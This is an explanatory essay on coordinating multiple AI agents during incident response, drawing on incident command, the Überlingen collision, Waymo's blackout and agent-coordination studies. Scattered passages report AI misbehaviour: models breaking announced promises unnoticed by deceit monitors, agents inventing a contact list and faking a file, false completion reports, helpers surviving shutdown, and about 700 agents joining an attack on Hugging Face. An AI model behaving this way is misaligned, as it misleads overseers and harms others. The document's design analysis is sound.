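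Parker tested the system on a laboratory version of a hazardous waste cleanup. Three robots had to find two spills in a room, move them to another place and periodically report their progress to people. No robot could move the spills until they were found, so while one robot searched, the others waited and their impatience levels rose slowly. When the robots' abilities changed during the experiments, the team reassigned work among its members. The experiments show that the method can work, but they don't measure how often a robot takes over at the wrong moment.

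Parker's *Adaptive Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Teams* describes a system for small to medium-sized teams with largely independent tasks, which limits what the shop can borrow from it. Two robots can briefly move waste from the same spill without much harm, but if B starts restarting servers before A has acquiesced, it can cause an outage like the second night's. B can use impatience to decide *when* to take over, but it should still revoke A's claim first.

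### Passing the incident upwards

On-call engineers use a fixed escalation order. An alert goes to the first person on the list, who has perhaps five minutes to acknowledge it. If that person doesn't acknowledge it in time, for example because their phone is off, the alert automatically goes to the next person, and eventually to a manager.

It handles a half-awake engineer badly. She presses "acknowledge", which stops the clock, and falls asleep again. Everybody else sees that she has the alert. Some alerting products therefore let an acknowledgement expire unless the engineer renews it or closes the alert. AI agents make an acknowledgement even weaker evidence, because a program can send one within milliseconds, before the model has read anything. The shop's ladder should ask for more as time passes:

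| Deadline | What the ladder requires | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00:10 | A confirms receipt | Offer the incident to B |
| 02:01 | A announces a plan | Offer the incident to B |
| 02:03 | The deployment system shows the first servers restored | B checks A's work and takes over if it has stalled |
| 02:07 | Payments are back to normal | B takes over, and an engineer gets a call |

On the first night, this ladder would have woken somebody at 02:07 at the latest, instead of leaving the fault until 07:00.

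Escalation ladders also fail when many agents escalate at once. Suppose ten people supervise a large fleet of agents and together answer 20 requests a minute. They can easily handle 15 a minute, but if a widespread fault raises the rate to 60, the queue grows by 40 a minute and reaches 1,200 after half an hour. An agent that asks for help at that point waits an hour. Each agent may be right to ask and to wait for an answer, but meanwhile nobody is working on the incidents.

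Something like this happened to Waymo's driverless taxis on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out the traffic lights across a third of San Francisco. The cars are meant to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, and that the resulting delays in some cases added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) describes cars that stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on. Waymo suspended its service and resumed it the next evening.

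Waymo's explanation fits what people saw on the streets, though the count of 7,000 crossings doesn't include how many cars waited or for how long. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the precaution dated from early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. Answering one car's confirmation request takes little work, but the blackout caused many cars to send requests at the same time, and a larger fleet meant more requests for the same group of people.

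Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing a street could require moving particular cars first. Remote assistance that treats every car as a separate case may struggle to do this. Waymo eventually told its cars to park and brought them back to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive, and later began updating their software to give them more information about regional power cuts.

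A company with many agents can prepare for this by grouping requests with the same cause, so that a person only has to answer once. At the shop, four agents that escalate the same fault should produce one call to the engineer. Each agent also needs a safe default in case no one answers. A car might park out of the way, and agent A might move customers to a healthy standby site, a step that is easy to reverse.

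### What agents report without being told

Announcements are useful only if agents make them and other agents read them. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents aren't asked to do either. Four agents each received a short arithmetic task and a store for saving intermediate results. Two of them each had half of the same calculation. For example, one had to add the digits of 861298 and the other the digits of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums, so neither could finish without the other's result. The instructions described the store as a convenience for the agents' own work and never mentioned other agents.

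When the instructions told agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to "check your workspace again before submitting", they read each other's entries in all 50 runs. Without those words, they did so in one run out of 50. A second team member rebuilt the experiment independently and got the same two figures. All the agents looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, and their partners usually saved a result one step later. In the original experiment, 99 of 100 agents looked again after that when they had the reminder, and none did without it.

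An agent at the shop could also miss A's plan if it read the incident record only once. The program around the model should therefore send new announcements to the agent instead of relying on it to check for them.

Models also differed in whether they saved anything. Gemini 3.7 Flash never saved its half of the calculation in 100 runs of the original version, and Claude Sonnet 5 saved its half in 9 of 50, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in every valid run. When a list of the store's contents included another agent's entry, an agent nearly always went on to read such an entry (493 of 501 runs across both versions of the main experiment).

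The agents that saved results were apparently keeping notes for themselves, since GPT-6 Astra saved its half just as often when each agent's store was hidden from its colleagues. Such notes may leave out what a colleague needs. In one run, two agents with separate tasks both saved their answers under the name "eighth_term", and the second answer silently overwrote the first. Entries at the shop should carry the agent's name and the incident number.

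These were small sums, and the agents didn't know they had colleagues, so agents told to work as a team would probably share more. Sharing can also go too far. An incident in July 2026 prompted the study. About 1,200 agents in OpenAI's test environments turned a shared software cache into a message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend logging who writes what in any memory agents share.

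### Whether to believe an announcement

An agent that says it will handle an incident may not do so. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six games. Each model was told what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked to choose. The models chose something other than what they had announced in 56.6% of cases.

One of the games was a volunteer's dilemma. A volunteer receives nothing, and everybody else gets $1 if at least one player volunteers. If nobody does, each player loses $5. The models broke between 35% and 41% of their promises in this game, with no clear trend as groups grew from three players to ten. Many of these broken promises made sense, though, because the best choice depends on what the others have announced:

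| The model announced | The others announced | Choice that pays best if they keep their word |
|---|---|---|
| It will volunteer | Nobody else will | Volunteer, as promised |
| It will volunteer | Somebody else will | Hold back |
| It won't volunteer | Nobody else will | Volunteer after all |
| It won't volunteer | Somebody else will | Hold back, as promised |

In groups of three, four and five, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini made the choice in the last column every time, judged by the majority of five answers. Suppose four agents all follow this sensible policy and every announcement arrives. If exactly one has promised to act, it acts and the rest hold back, which is ideal. If two have promised, each sees the other's promise and backs out, so nobody acts. If none has promised, all four act and their responses collide.

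Keeping every promise doesn't solve this either. Qwen3-235B did so in groups of three and four, so when it had promised not to volunteer, it didn't, even if nobody else was going to. The shop needs a method that leaves exactly one agent promising to respond, such as an atomic claim, and a deadline after which the others stop relying on that promise.

The experiment probably exaggerates how often the shop's agents would break their promises. The models were prompted to maximise their own payout, whereas A to D share a goal. The models also hadn't made the announcements themselves. Shi and colleagues expect that models which break assigned promises would break their own as well, but a promise that comes from an agent's own reasoning seems more likely to match what it does next. These differences give less reason to doubt the other main finding, that for most of the models, the written reasoning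 usually showed no awareness of breaking a promise. A monitor that looks for signs of deceit would therefore miss many broken promises that it could catch by comparing each announced plan with the commands that follow.

Reports of completion can also be wrong without any intent to mislead. At Cursor, the agent that combined planning with execution sometimes declared the project finished too early. Abrahamsson and colleagues found a possible cause when some OpenAI models put several commands into one reply. A few of these replies saved a result, listed the store and submitted the final answer all at once, so the model had settled on its answer before it could see the list. In at least one reply, the model made up the list. An agent at the shop that wrote "roll back, check payments, report fixed" in a single reply could announce a successful check that never happened.

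The program around the agent can prevent this by running one command at a time and returning the real result before accepting the next. When A reports that the payments are fixed, the monitoring system should check them and close the incident only if they have stayed normal for, say, two minutes. Otherwise, the incident stays open and the ladder's timer keeps running.

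## Lessons from incident command

One responder is enough for the shop's payment fault if the rollback works. Suppose it fails, and at 02:06 a third of payments are still failing, the database is slowing down and customers are complaining. All four agents now have useful work to do. Emergency services handle incidents like this by appointing an *incident commander*, one person with authority over everyone working on the incident.

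### Rules from a fire season

In 1970, wildfires in California burned more than half a million acres in 13 days, destroyed 700 structures and killed 16 people. FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System* records that the firefighting agencies cooperated as best they could, but that communication and coordination problems hampered them. *History of ICS*, by the training company EMSICS, describes fire engines passing each other in opposite directions and several agencies setting up separate command posts for the same incident. The US Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)* adds that too many people reported to one supervisor.

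FIRESCOPE, a research programme funded by Congress, produced the Incident Command System (ICS). The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) later built it into a national system for everything from traffic accidents to major disasters, as FEMA's *An Introduction to the National Incident Management System* explains. The table applies the system's main rules to the shop.

| Rule | Failure it mainly prevents | How |
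|---|---|---|
| Each person has one supervisor | Colliding responses | B can't receive one order to restart the standby site and another to leave it alone |
| Each supervisor has only a few people | Missed response | The commander has time to notice that a task has stalled |
| Responders check in before working | Both | The commander knows who is free, and nobody starts a repair unannounced |
| Command changes hands explicitly | Both | The agents don't end up with two commanders, or with none |
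| Agencies that share authority command jointly | Both | The shop and its card company agree on one plan that covers the systems of both |

FEMA's guidance has long recommended three to seven people per supervisor, with five as the usual target. If the commander and each supervisor direct five people, the commander can reach 25 workers through one layer of supervisors and 125 through two. But each layer delays reports. If a supervisor takes 20 seconds to read a report and pass it on, a report that crosses two layers reaches the commander 40 seconds late.

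Joint command, which FEMA calls *unified command*, is for incidents where no agency can lawfully give orders to all the others. At a chemical spill, for example, the fire service and the police may each have legal duties. Their commanders agree on one set of objectives, and a single operations chief directs the work. This prevents contradictory orders only if the commanders agree, and a long argument between them could cause a missed response.

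A small incident doesn't need all this structure. Under FEMA's *NIMS Basic* (2006), a commander fills only the positions the task requires, and the work of any unfilled position passes to the next level up. At the shop, the agent that claims an incident could therefore command it by default and do all the work itself, handing out roles only if its first repair failed. A simple rollback would then take no longer than before, and if nobody had been assigned to tell customers, the commander would be responsible for telling them.

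### Freelancing

Firefighters use the word *freelancing* for acting outside the command, usually with good intentions. A firefighter who enters a burning building without telling the commander may still be inside when everybody else withdraws, and nobody will know to search for them. A freelancer can also endanger other crews. Breaking a window lets in air, which can drive the fire towards people inside, and a hose aimed through it can push heat and steam at them. Either action might be sensible in an empty building, but the freelancer can't judge that without knowing where the others are, and keeping track of them is the commander's job.

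Freelancing can also cause a missed response. If a crew leaves its assigned position to help somewhere more urgent, the commander still believes someone is covering that position.

### Incident command at Google

Software engineers have adapted ICS to computer failures. Google's *Managing Incidents* illustrates its version with a fictional engineer, Mary, who is on call when one of her company's five data centres stops serving customers. Two more soon fail, and the traffic overloads the remaining two. Mary restores the previous software release, but that doesn't help. She wakes a colleague, Josephine, who wrote much of the code. Two other colleagues log in to look around, and senior managers keep asking Mary when the service will be back.

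Without telling Mary, Josephine calls Malcolm, who is sure he can make the remaining servers run better by changing how they use their processors. He installs the change, and the servers restart within seconds, then crash. Everybody in the story is doing their job as they see it, but Mary is too busy with the fault to coordinate the others, and Malcolm changes the system without asking her.

Google divides incident response into four roles. The incident commander keeps track of the whole incident, assigns the other roles and holds any that nobody else has. The operations lead directs the repair, and the operations team should be the only group that changes the system. The communications lead sends updates. The planning lead arranges handovers and tracks every departure from the system's normal state so that the team can reverse temporary changes afterwards.

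In the retelling, Mary asks Sabrina to take command as soon as the second data centre fails, and keeps working on the repair herself. Sabrina writes the updates and keeps a shared record of what the team has tried. She tells Josephine and Robin, another colleague, to put Mary's tasks first and to keep Mary informed of anything else they do. At six o'clock they hand over to another office, which limits the damage overnight. The outgoing commander asks, "You're now the incident commander, okay?" and stays on the line until the successor gives a firm answer.

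The story is invented, so its good ending isn't evidence that the method works. Google does report that the method shortened its average recovery time, but gives no figures. It also argues that people with clearly separate roles have *more* freedom to act, because they don't need to second-guess their colleagues. This applies directly to the first night at the shop, when the agents second-guessed each other.

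The company can enforce the rule about operations more strictly than Google can with people. When an agent declares an incident, the gateway that checks commands could refuse changes from every agent except those assigned to operations. But if those agents crashed, nobody could make changes, so the commander must be able to transfer the permission quickly.

Google's tests for declaring an incident are also too slow for agents. A team declares one if it needs a second team, if customers can see the fault, or if an hour of concentrated work hasn't solved it. An agent that makes five-minute repairs could declare an incident as soon as its first repair fails.

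### Two authorities at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying passengers west towards Barcelona and a Boeing carrying cargo north towards Brussels were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance unit that works without help from the ground.

Each unit tracks nearby aircraft by radio and estimates the time until they are closest by dividing the distance by the speed at which they are converging. Two aircraft seven nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots have 35 seconds. At that height, the units respond in stages:

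1. With 48 seconds left, a unit warns its crew of traffic.
2. With 35 seconds left, it calculates whether climbing or descending would separate the aircraft further. If the other unit has already sent its choice, it takes the opposite direction.
3. It announces the manoeuvre to its crew, an instruction known as a *resolution advisory*.
4. It sends its choice to the other unit once a second, which restricts that unit to the opposite direction.

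One unit usually detects the danger slightly before the other, so its choice decides both manoeuvres. If both choose at the same moment and pick the same direction, the aircraft with the higher radio identification number switches to the other direction. The alphabetical rule would break a tie at the shop in the same way.

The aircraft's collision-avoidance units worked at Überlingen. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), and *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, from the American aviation regulator (FAA), describe the sequence of events.

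| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both units warn their crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend 1,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev's unit advises a climb and the Boeing's a descent; both aircraft descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 21:35:10 | The Boeing's unit advises a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller doesn't notice |
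| 21:35:24 | The Tupolev's unit advises a faster climb |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

The Tupolev's copilot twice pointed out that the unit was telling them to climb. The commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev crew's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions, but the Boeing's airline had trained its crews to follow the unit. According to the FAA, the investigators concluded that both crews followed the procedures they had learned.

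Either procedure would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had used it. If both had followed their units, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. If both had followed only the controller, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. Similarly, on the second night at the shop, A and B each followed a good rule, but the rules were different.

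The accident also included something close to a missed response. The Zurich controller was working alone at two screens while his colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled his visual warning system. A controller in Karlsruhe received a warning more than two minutes before the collision but couldn't reach Zurich by phone. He could have broadcast a general warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required him to coordinate with the responsible controller before acting outside his own area.

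An earlier near-collision had shown the danger of conflicting orders. In January 2001, a controller in Japan confused two airliners and told the wrong one to descend. Its crew obeyed, although their collision-avoidance unit was advising a climb. The other aircraft was also descending, on its own unit's advice. Both crews acted at the last moment to avoid a collision, and nine people were seriously injured.

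Guidance from 1997 told pilots to follow their collision-avoidance unit if its advisory conflicted with a controller's instruction. *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures*, a letter sent to governments in August 2002 by ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, repeated this guidance and explained that the controller may not know about the advisory. A crew that ignores an advisory also restricts the choices of the other aircraft's unit, making it less effective than if the first aircraft had carried no unit. An agent that announces one repair and then makes another could mislead other agents in the same way.

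Under ICAO's procedures, once a pilot reports following an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the controller's instructions. ICAO strengthened the rules for pilots in March 2003, effective that November. Pilots may still refuse an advisory that would endanger the aircraft, and warnings about the ground take priority over TCAS.

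Engineers also worked on the units so they could recover when one crew went the wrong way. The software could already reverse both advisories, but it had trouble recognising the need to when the aircraft were descending together. EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004) notes that one proposed correction could help in only half the cases of one such problem, because the aircraft with the lower identification number controlled the choice of direction. This fixed ranking settled ties quickly, but it gave control to one aircraft regardless of which crew was following its advisory. A new version in 2008 added more ways to reverse advisories.

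### Evidence that command helps

Researchers can't run randomized experiments with real fires to compare command systems, and there is surprisingly little evidence about ICS itself. Stambler and Barbera, in *Engineering the Incident Command and Multiagency Coordination Systems*, observe that even its original research and development is poorly documented for such a prominent system.

Medical simulations provide better tests of leadership. In a trial that Sabina Hunziker and colleagues in Basel published in 2010, 237 medical students worked in teams of three on a simulated patient whose heart had stopped. Some then received a short lesson on leadership and communication, and others a lesson on positioning their arms and shoulders. Four months later, teams taught leadership typically started resuscitation after 44 seconds, compared with 67 for the others, and kept it going for 120 of the first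 180 seconds, compared with 87. Teams taught positioning had better arm and shoulder positions.

The trial supports teaching people to lead and speak clearly, which is only part of what ICS requires. It measured how a team treated a mannequin, not whether patients survived. The safety-lead experiment with AI agents is only partial evidence for named roles, because the lead also had extra powers.

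The disaster researchers Buck, Trainor and Aguirre argued in 2006 that ICS is only a partial solution. They found that it works best when its users already form a community and the demands are routine for them, and less well when the response involves a lot of improvisation. Another 2009 simulation by Hunziker's group gives some support to the importance of familiarity. Teams of doctors who were together before the patient's heart stopped gave 124 seconds of resuscitation in the first three minutes, while teams that had to form during the emergency gave 93.

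Supporters of ICS can reply that this is a reason to practise. Google warns that incident management skills fade quickly without use, and recommends managing routine changes the same way so that engineers stay familiar with the process. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Introduction to the Unified Command for All-Hazard Incidents* trains officers in the needs of other agencies. Practice is a good answer for organisations that can train together, but it does much less for volunteers who arrive at a disaster unannounced and have never heard of ICS.

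### When the responders are copies

Four copies of one model are in some ways ideal subordinates. The company can give them all the same procedures at once, and they don't need years of working together to learn a shared vocabulary. They may also keep to their assignments more closely than Malcolm did. Agents from different companies are more like the improvised groups that worry disaster researchers. *Introduction to ICS for Schools* (2007) lists common terminology among the basic features of ICS, and Reid and colleagues want companies to define terms such as "authorise payment" before their agents work together. Agents can misunderstand each other even when they use a form with fixed fields, if they interpret a field differently.

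Obedience causes a problem when the commander's division of the work leaves a gap. Suppose A takes command and assigns B to the payment servers, C to the database and D to customer messages. D notices that the standby site is running out of storage. If D keeps to its assignment, as the coders in the sepsis experiment kept to their own parts of the program, nobody will deal with the shortage. But if D starts deleting files on its own initiative, it is freelancing.

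A better rule would let any agent report any hazard and require the commander to assign it or explicitly decline to. The company could also give D an exception that the controller in Karlsruhe didn't have, and let it act if it receives no answer within, say, 30 seconds. D would be limited to a short list of reversible actions that can't interfere with the other agents' repairs.

A mistaken commander is more dangerous, because its mistake reaches every agent. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a system in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. If A wrongly blames the database and directs all its colleagues there, three competent agents will waste time on the wrong system.

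Without a commander, agents can also persist in a mistake. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in which four agents from more than one company were organising an event. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked a Claude model to look it up. The Claude model created an empty file with a suitable name instead of reporting that there was no list, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

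At the shop, one agent could therefore diagnose the fault before reading the commander's view. Using a different model for that agent would make a shared mistake less likely, although the mixed group in the experiment shows that variety doesn't guarantee this. The agent also needs some power to act when it disagrees. The Tupolev's copilot saw the contradiction and spoke up, but the descent continued. If the agent disagrees with the commander, the company could block any irreversible repair until a person or a further check settles the question, while still allowing a rollback that the agents can easily undo.

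Subordinates also have to know which orders are genuine. If D has only read access, it might ask B to restart a server, and B might comply because models tend to treat a message from another agent as a legitimate instruction. Security engineers call this a *confused deputy*. Reid and colleagues advise checking the authority behind every privileged action when it happens, since an agent may have lost its authority after the task began. B should therefore look up the current commander in the record instead of trusting a message sent in the commander's name.

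### Where a person should hold command

A person can't approve every step of a five-minute repair at two in the morning. In August 2026 guidance for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues recommend letting automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions. A person should still review actions that are irreversible, high-impact or unfamiliar, that affect outsiders, or that the agents have little confidence in. At the shop, agents could roll back a release or move customers to a healthy standby site without approval. They should wait for an engineer before restoring an old copy of the order database, because that would erase recent orders.

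The engineer also needs the power to stop agents, take away their access and reverse their actions. Otherwise, Reid and colleagues warn, people can approve repairs but not intervene in them. If the commander, A, has launched helper agents for parts of the repair, they may keep working after A shuts down. Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down a commander should also shut down its helpers, and that every helper should have a time limit in case the shutdown signal fails.

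The Überlingen collision shows the danger of using this power without knowing what the agents are already doing. Suppose an engineer wakes up, sees the failing payments and tells B to restart the standby site, unaware that A is about to move customers there. The engineer outranks both agents, but an order to only one of them can still make their actions conflict. The engineer should first check which agent has claimed which task, and the BFU's recommendation to send resolution advisories to controllers automatically would have given controllers similar information. The new order should then go through the same record as the agents' claims, so that A loses its claim and stops at a safe point before B begins. Ordering all the agents to stop is simpler, because the order doesn't depend on what each one is doing, though a half-finished rollback may still need attention.

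Human command also fails if people have too much to review, as happened with Waymo's taxis in the San Francisco blackout. Reid and colleagues advise setting a maximum load in advance. When requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. People who only approve agents' proposals may also gradually lose the skill to judge them, so Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some decisions for humans.

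Reid and colleagues propose measuring whether reviewers are really in command by slipping known errors into their queue and counting how many they catch at their normal workload. The shop could include a plan to restart the standby site while customers are using it, and make sure the gateway would block the command if an engineer approved it.

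## Limiting the damage when several agents act

Some commands will collide whatever rule the shop's agents follow, because a lease can expire in the middle of a repair and an agent can send a command before another agent's announcement arrives. The company can limit the damage by choosing commands that do little harm when they collide and preparing to reverse the more harmful ones.

### Commands that are safe to repeat

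Suppose the shop's faulty release is number 42, and A and B both roll it back. If both send "go back to the previous release", the second command reinstalls release 42, because 42 is by then the previous release. If both send "run release 41", the second command changes nothing. An action like this, which has the same effect whether agents do it once or several times, is *idempotent*.

Lyu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change. The first sets a value regardless of what was there before, as when an agent overwrites a setting, and repeating it is harmless. The second builds on what is already there, so two requests to create an entry produce two entries. A single agent can cause the same problem. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, describes an agent that charges an account, gets no clear reply and tries again, so the customer pays twice.

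A charge or a refund is hard to phrase as an end result ("make it so that…"), but the agent can attach an *idempotency key*, a label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeat and ignore it. In *Tracking State Footprints*, Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027) propose deriving the key from the task's identifier, so that a restarted agent doesn't repeat what it did before the crash. With several responders, the key has to come from the incident, for example by combining the incident and order numbers. If agents A and B each make up their own key for the same refund, the payment system will pay it twice.

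Idempotent commands can still do harm if they run at the wrong moment. Restarting a server twice leaves it running, but if B restarts it just as it recovers from A's restart, customers wait another five minutes. Similarly, a delayed "run release 41" could remove a corrected release, 43, that an engineer has installed. Adding a condition ("run release 41 if release 42 is running") prevents that. Neither idempotence nor conditions would have helped on the second night, when A redirected traffic and B restarted servers, because each command was safe to repeat and the damage came from combining them.

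### Many agents looking, one making changes

All four agents can investigate at once, because reading a log seldom harms anything, but only one at a time may make changes. This limit applies across incidents, so an agent repairing payments and another repairing the database would have to take turns even though their alerts are separate. The limit is a stricter version of Google's rule that only the operations team changes the system.

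Having agents take turns making changes delays only part of their work, because they can all inspect the system in parallel. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) recorded the commands of three AI agents repairing faults in live test systems. Between 60% and 72% of the agents' actions only inspected the system, and they typically made 19 to 28 inspections before their first change. Agents do lose time if the one with the right to make changes keeps it while thinking, so that right should expire after a set time, like a lease.

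An agent that receives the right to act must also check the system again before using it. On the second night, A would have moved the customers to the standby site and then passed the right to B. B's earlier reading showed no customers there, so B would have restarted the site unless it checked again.

### Preparing to undo

The information needed to reverse a change may be gone by the time anyone wants to reverse it. For example, a deleted database cannot be reconstructed from the command that deleted it. In CoAgent, Lyu and colleagues' system, each tool that makes a reversible change therefore has three parts. The first saves whatever a reversal would need, the second makes the change, and the third restores the earlier state. Before a database is deleted, the first part would copy its structure and contents.

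Undoing one agent's change can spoil another's. Suppose agent A moves customers to the standby site and agent B then restarts the original servers. If A reverses its move, it sends the customers to servers that are still starting up. A therefore needs the right to make changes before it starts an undo, just as it does for any other change.

Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Mraz and colleagues describe two ways to limit the harm. The agent can compensate afterwards, for example by refunding a mistaken charge, or the outside system can treat the request as tentative until the agent confirms it. *Cordon* (2026) holds back an agent's outgoing actions, checks them together with the rest of the task, and only then releases them. The shop could treat notices to customers this way. It couldn't hold back a rollback, because A can't tell whether the repair worked until it sees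 whether the payments recover. Mraz and colleagues note that in incident response, effects are visible at once and often irreversible. Sales lost before an action is undone also stay lost, even if the undo is perfect.

### Limits on the size of a change

If an agent may restart only one of the shop's ten servers at a time, a mistaken restart affects a tenth of the customers. The limit has to apply to all four agents together, because if each could take two servers out of service, they could take out eight without breaking any rule. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) put a program between their agent and the live system. The program checks the target of every change and limits the changes in each working session. For the shop, it would need to count all four agents' changes together.

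Small limits also slow down good repairs. Restarting ten servers one at a time, at five minutes each, takes 50 minutes, and payments keep failing on the servers the agent hasn't reached. A sensible compromise is to start with one server and raise the limit once it recovers.

### Two successful agents and a surviving fault

Lyu and colleagues measured a collision in which neither agent made a mistake. On a live test cluster, a group of machines running one application, a bad release had put the wrong software version into several services. Agent A had to find and repair all the affected services. Agent B had a separate job, preparing a *canary* for a service called geo. A canary is a trial copy that later receives a small share of the real traffic, and this one had to match the version geo was running.

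| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The bad release is in place in geo and two other services |
| Before 4.5 seconds | A lists the services and finds three to repair |
| 4.5 seconds | B reads which version geo is running, and it is the faulty one |
| 6.1 seconds | B creates the canary with the faulty version |
| 8.2 seconds | A repairs the three services |

Both agents reported success. A's final check listed the canary, but A judged it outside the incident. The canary wasn't receiving traffic yet, so it didn't set off an alarm, and the fault would have reached customers at the next release. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired version. If B had gone first, A would have found four faulty services instead of three.

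Giving the agents separate areas of work would not have helped, because they already had them. A changed only existing services, and B only created a new one. Separate areas stop agents from overwriting each other's changes, but B went wrong by reading something that A was about to correct.

In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each coding agent in a team its own files but let them all work in one shared folder. Their system rejected an agent's change if any file the agent had read had since changed. Teams of up to four agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed an average of 82.5% of each project's tests. When each agent had its own copy of the project and the team merged the copies at the end, the average was 63.8%, slightly below a single agent's 66.4%.

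In the canary run, a check like this would have accepted B's change, because nothing B had read was out of date at 6.1 seconds. It would have rejected A's repair two seconds later if the list of services counted as something A had read. A would then have looked again and found the canary. But the same check could delay an urgent rollback at the shop because a colleague had edited something irrelevant.

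### A fixed order, with notices

CoAgent lets the affected agent judge whether a change matters. It works as follows:

1. Before the agents start, CoAgent puts them in a fixed order. The final result must match what they would have produced by working one after another in that order.
2. All the agents then work at the same time, and their changes normally take effect immediately. An agent that reads a value sees the changes that earlier agents have made so far, but none by later agents.
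3. If an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has already read, CoAgent sends the later agent a notice with the new value. That agent decides whether its plan still holds and corrects only the parts that don't.
4. If an earlier agent's change arrives after a later agent's change to the same thing, CoAgent undoes the later change and makes both in the right order. It skips this when the later change would simply overwrite the earlier one.
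5. A change that nobody can undo has to wait until all the earlier agents have finished.

A fixed order among the agents prevents an endless exchange of notices. Suppose one agent must set x to half of y, and another must set y to half of x. If each receives a notice whenever the other makes a change, each correction triggers another. With a fixed order, notices go only from earlier agents to later ones. The first agent sets x to half of y, the second sets y to half of the new x, and both stop.

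In the canary run under CoAgent, A came before B. When A repaired geo, B received a notice, reread the version and corrected one setting on the canary. B finished the correction 6.4 seconds after A's repair and kept the rest of its work.

Lyu and colleagues compared CoAgent with four alternatives on ten pairs of tasks, five from simulated office work and five from repairs on a live cluster, with ten trials of each pair. Under *locking*, an agent reserves everything it reads or changes until it finishes. Under *abort and retry*, agents work freely, but an agent has to start again if its information goes out of date. Usage is measured in *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

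| Method | Time for the canary pair | Average speed, ten pairs | Other results, ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 50.2 seconds | 1 | The standard for correctness and cost |
| No coordination | 31.8 seconds, wrong result | About 1.5 | Correct in 13% of trials |
| Locking | 53.1 seconds | 1.04 | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Abort and retry | 63.7 seconds | 0.93 | 0.95 restarts per trial, 1.83 times the tokens |
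| CoAgent | 32.8 seconds | 1.4 | Within 5% of the standard for correctness, 1.15 times the tokens |

Locking did badly because agents read much of the system before they change anything. Each agent reserved what it read, and then neither could change what the other had reserved. CoAgent's errors came from agents wrongly deciding that a notice didn't matter, which happened in five of its 100 trials. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model, and a stronger one might misjudge fewer notices.

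The researchers built every pair of tasks to conflict, so the 13% is weak evidence of how often uncoordinated agents go wrong in ordinary work. They also tested only two agents at a time.

CoAgent's guarantee covers the state of the system once every agent has finished, but the failure on the shop's second night happened before then. Suppose A comes first in the order and B's restart counts as reversible. B restarts the standby site, A moves the customers there, and the whole shop is down by the time B receives a notice. To prevent this, the designer would have to mark the restart as irreversible so that it waited for A to finish. B might then wait forever if A crashed, so A would also need a deadline.

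CoAgent also needs a record of what each command reads and changes, which it can't get from free-form commands. A second agent therefore builds tools on request, listing each tool's effects and including an undo where possible. Over 71 repair and diagnosis tasks, it built 25 tools. Of these, 12 changed the system, and all 12 had a working undo. An agent using these tools completed 63 of the tasks, compared with 45 for an agent typing its own commands. Lyu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the list of tools, which served as a reminder of what to check.

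### Repairs that must not make things worse

STRATUS, a team of repair agents from Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, avoids simultaneous changes altogether. One agent detects faults and another diagnoses them, and neither can change anything. A third makes repairs and a fourth undoes them, but never at the same time. The system also measures how bad things are with a *severity* score, a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. Every repair follows the same procedure:

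1. The repair agent records the current state and its severity.
2. It runs up to 20 commands. The limit also restricts how long one repair can keep other changes waiting.
3. It measures the severity again. If the score is no higher than before, the changes stay. If it is higher, or the system has crashed, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

The score may rise during a repair. In one of the researchers' examples, emptying a faulty machine raises the score from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, and the changes stay. In another, a bad software version raises it from 15 to 30, and undoing the change returns it to 15. The rule therefore doesn't protect customers during a repair. It also depends on reversing every change, so STRATUS rejects or replaces commands it can't undo, for example by moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

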